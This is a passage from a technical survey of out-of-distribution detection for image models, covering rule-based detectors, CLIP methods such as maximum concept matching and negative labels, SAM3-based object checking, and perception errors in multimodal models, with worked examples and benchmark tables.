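A harder benchmark, *VID-AD* (2026), keeps the rules the same while the background, lighting or sharpness changes. Ji and colleagues reach 93.6% on its 50 tasks, which cover ten scenes under five conditions. In *EviRef*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach 92.1% with 50 normal images per task and no labelled parts. Their system compares the area each kind of part covers and the arrangement of the parts with what is usual in those images. Language models can also help with the rules. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic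 Anomalies* (2026) describes one system whose rules were first proposed by a language model and another in which a language model writes the code that checks experts' rules.

The circularity returns when a part is new. Huang and colleagues explain that their system has no category for kinds of parts absent from the normal images, so it may label a new part as a familiar one. The areas and positions then look right, and the image breaks no rule. They also compare the features of the whole image with those of the nearest normal images to catch such cases. The system therefore relies on distances between features to detect unfamiliar objects, and it inherits the weaknesses of those distances.

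A blue stop sign is a known colour on a known shape, so it resembles a factory fault more than an unfamiliar object. A rule that stop signs are red should catch it if the colour detector responds to colour rather than to shape. An engineer could encourage this by recolouring some training signs and correcting their colour labels, so that octagons are no longer always red. Ji and colleagues do something similar when they add, remove or move parts in training pictures and update the labels to match.

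Someone still has to think of each concept in advance. A red octagon that says "SHOP" satisfies the stop sign rule if the class detector classifies it as a stop sign, because the rule covers only colour and shape. To detect this sign as out-of-distribution, an engineer would have to add a rule about the word and train another network to read it.

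## Describing normal images in words with vision-language models

An engineer who relies on logical rules has to train one more network to catch the octagon that says "SHOP". A vision-language model learns from captioned pictures, so it has already connected a huge number of words to pixels. An engineer can describe normal images to it with a list of words, such as the names of the 43 German traffic signs.

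Most of these detectors use CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and all embeddings have the same length. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images to bring each image's embedding close to that of its caption.

### Comparing an image with the class names

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), which works in four steps:

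1. Put each class name into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a stop sign", and compute its embedding.
2. Compute the embedding of the new image.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence. This means scaling both embeddings to length 1, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products.
4. Apply the softmax to the similarities, and flag the image if the largest result is too low.

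If embeddings had only two numbers, a sentence at (0.6, 0.8) and an image at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real CLIP embeddings have at least 512 numbers, and the similarities are much lower, typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one. The invented similarities below are in that range:

| Class name | Photograph of a stop sign | Photograph of a tomato |
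|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Give-way sign | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| No-entry sign | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| MCM score | 35.1% | 34.0% |

The scores are close, but a threshold between them separates the two photographs. Each score depends almost entirely on how far the best match is above the average match, a gap of 0.053 for the sign and 0.020 for the tomato. Ming and colleagues observed that outliers tend to match all the class names about equally badly. With ImageNet as the normal collection, using the largest similarity without the softmax missed 69.1% of outliers, while MCM missed 42.7%.

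Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) measure this gap directly in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using only the best-matching classes because the many irrelevant ones mostly add noise. Both scores, like ordinary class probabilities, depend only on the differences between how well the image matches each class, so an image that matches every class badly can still pass as normal.

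Words add useful information to CLIP's image features. The Mahalanobis distance on those features alone had an average AUROC of 73.1% on ImageNet, while MCM reached 90.8% without any training images. Training images still helped, though. When Ming and colleagues fine-tuned a larger CLIP on ImageNet and used the energy score, it missed 29.4% of outliers, compared with 38.2% for MCM on the same model.

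### Adding words for what isn't normal

MCM can only compare the tomato with traffic signs. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, also compare each image with about 10,000 "negative labels", words for things that aren't in the training classes. They start with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keep those whose embeddings are farthest from the class names. The score is

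S(x) = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over the class names and B is the same sum over the negative labels. A low score marks an outlier.

Suppose the negative labels are "tomato" and "carpet". The photograph of the tomato has a similarity of 0.30 to "tomato" and 0.10 to "carpet", so B is about e³⁰, while A is about 1.15 · e¹⁶. The photograph's score is therefore about one in a million. The stop sign has a similarity of 0.10 to both words, and its score is almost exactly 1.

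The table shows the share of outliers that each method missed (FPR95) in tests by Jiang and colleagues, with ImageNet as the normal collection:

| Outliers | MCM | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 32.2% | 1.9% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 38.8% | 20.5% |
| Scenes (Places) | 46.2% | 35.6% |
| Textures | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Average | 43.9% | 25.4% |

The choice of words affects how many outliers the detector misses. It missed an average of 34.7% with 10,000 random words, compared with 36.1% with 1,000 well-chosen words and 31.7% with 50,000.

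Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a long list of negative labels helps. The model counts how many of the labels match an image. Suppose each label has a 1% chance of matching a normal image and a 2% chance of matching an outlier. With 100 labels, the expected counts are 1 and 2, so a normal image can easily match more labels than an outlier by chance. With 10,000 labels, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14. The model assumes that the labels match independently, but a longer list contains more overlapping words and more words that resemble the class names.

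It also assumes that outliers match the negative labels more often than normal images do. The list is therefore another guess about the outliers, like the density q in the likelihood ratio. A blue stop sign probably breaks this assumption because it still looks like a stop sign. "Blue" could be a negative label, but many normal German signs are blue too. The phrase "blue stop sign" would be more useful, but the selection procedure would probably reject it for being too close to "stop sign".

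### Letting a language model write the list

A language model can suggest words that suit a particular set of classes. *NegAS* (2026) gives the model the class names, asks for candidate negative labels and keeps those least similar to the classes. It discards suggestions such as "school bus" and "sofa" because they overlap with known classes. This avoids rejecting ordinary buses, but for a network trained on violins, the same filter could remove "viola", and violas are among the hardest outliers to detect. EOE, described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), also relies on a language model's knowledge instead of collecting real outliers.

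*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft descriptions of what each class is and what it isn't. Training then adjusts both sets of descriptions and passes their content to the image side of the detector. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on eight collections of outliers, using five language models.

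Other researchers doubt that adding more words will solve the problem. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) criticizes these methods for relying on good guesses about outliers and on careful wording, and it uses only normal data instead. *DualCnst* (Le, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding words alone ignores useful visual information, so its detector checks an image's consistency with both text and images.

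### Checking each object against its name

*UNI-OOD*, a 2026 paper, points out that most of these methods assume one dominant object per image, although a street scene contains many. Its detector uses separate pairs of image and text networks for an object and its background, and needs a few normal examples for fine-tuning.

Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026), in *SAM3-O2D2*, need no fine-tuning. They use SAM3, a model that finds every object in a picture that fits a given word, to check the output of an ordinary object detector:

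1. The object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class. It might label an elephant "cow", for example, because "elephant" isn't one of its classes.
2. SAM3 searches the same picture for "cow".
3. The system compares the boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 of 15,000 pixels, which gives 0.33.
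4. If SAM3 has found a cow with enough confidence, and the result of step 3 is at least 0.2, the object counts as normal. Otherwise the system flags it.

The table gives AUROC, followed by FPR95. Pascal-VOC contains everyday objects and BDD100K contains driving scenes.

| Normal objects | Outliers | UNI-OOD | SAM3-O2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-VOC | MS-COCO | 95.1% / 22.2% | 97.5% / 6.6% |
| Pascal-VOC | OpenImages | 96.3% / 14.3% | 94.6% / 16.5% |
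| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 95.9% / 11.3% | 98.5% / 4.6% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 98.5% / 3.7% | 98.4% / 5.0% |

A detector can do well on these tests without any words. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compare an object's features only with those of normal objects in boxes of similar size. With a different object detector, they report AUROCs of 91.5% to 97.5% on the same four pairs of collections. They warn that the normal objects and the outliers come from different collections, so a detector may succeed partly by recognising which collection a picture comes from.

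Görnhardt and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this problem, with known and unknown objects in the same MS-COCO photographs. The system's AUROC was 94.1%. Its FPR95 was 16.2%, which means it missed about one unknown object in six.

The system's mistakes are easy to understand. SAM3 didn't confirm an armchair as a "chair", which caused a false alarm, and it accepted a pineapple as a "potted plant". On Pascal-VOC, the system wrongly flagged 5% of objects. Most of these false alarms were useful, because in nearly all of them the object detector had chosen the wrong class or drawn a box around nothing.

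A more serious gap is that SAM3 checks only objects that the object detector has already found, so if a car's detector overlooks an elephant, the system won't flag it. The detector reported nothing in 37% to 76% of the pictures in the outlier collections, depending on the test.

### What a list of words leaves out

Class names describe what a picture shows but give little information about how it looks. Liang, Hou and colleagues note that detectors built on extra vocabulary generally handle only semantic shift. *A General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework* points out that real systems also encounter sensor malfunctions, environmental changes and labelling errors. A photograph of a stop sign taken through a cracked lens still matches "stop sign". Treating it as normal is correct under the class definition but wrong if the operating domain requires a working camera.

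An engineer could add phrases about appearance, but then has to decide which appearances are normal. Ming and colleagues improved MCM by averaging five sentences per class, one of which was "a blurry photo of a" followed by the class name. They used this phrase to describe normal images, but an engineer looking for camera faults might use it as a negative label. Other properties, such as the exact noise pattern of an ageing sensor, are hard to put into words.

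Some properties of normal images are hard to think of, even though they are easy to put into words. For example, "no white products" is a clear description of FashionMNIST, but only someone who knew how Xiao and colleagues had selected the photographs would write it.

SAM3 accepts adjectives, and Görnhardt and colleagues suggest adding them to the class names. For the blue stop sign, the system could search for "red stop sign" and flag the sign if SAM3 finds none. This is the colour rule from the previous section, with SAM3 in place of the colour detector. SAM3 was probably trained on octagons in many colours, so it should be less likely than a network trained only on German signs to treat every octagon as red. However, Görnhardt and colleagues haven't tested adjectives, and SAM3 would have to give the colour enough weight to reject an object that is otherwise clearly a stop sign.

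### Outliers the model has already seen

Researchers call most of these detectors "zero-shot". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) explains that the term only means that the method uses no normal images, not that the outliers are new to the model. Ming and colleagues explicitly define outliers relative to the list of class names, not CLIP's training data.

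CLIP's training pictures almost certainly include plants, wolves and striped fabrics. When a CLIP detector flags a plant from iNaturalist, it has probably recognised something familiar that isn't on the list of normal classes. As with the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, this is little evidence that it would detect something absent from its training data. Testing that would require pictures of objects that didn't exist when the developers collected the data.

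Most strange things a car might encounter on the road, such as an elephant or a sofa, appear in many pictures on the web. But a new kind of delivery robot may have no common name and no pictures in the training data.

### When the model misreads the picture

Large multimodal models, which answer written questions about pictures, could in principle compare an image with a full description, such as "a red octagon with the word STOP in white letters". They could read the word "SHOP" without a specially trained network. The description would still be only as reliable as the model's perception of colours, shapes and letters.

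These models still make mistakes on simple visual questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

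The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Consistency matters for a detector in a car because the same sign appears in many slightly different frames. The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

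A second model may not catch the first model's mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to reasoning. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

On other visual tasks, the best models already do better than people. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the human participants in every category of questions about the positions of objects in real scenes. On questions about distance limits, such as how many objects are near another, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions. An engineer therefore can't assume that a condition that is easy for a person to check is also easy for a model, and has to test the model on each condition in the description.
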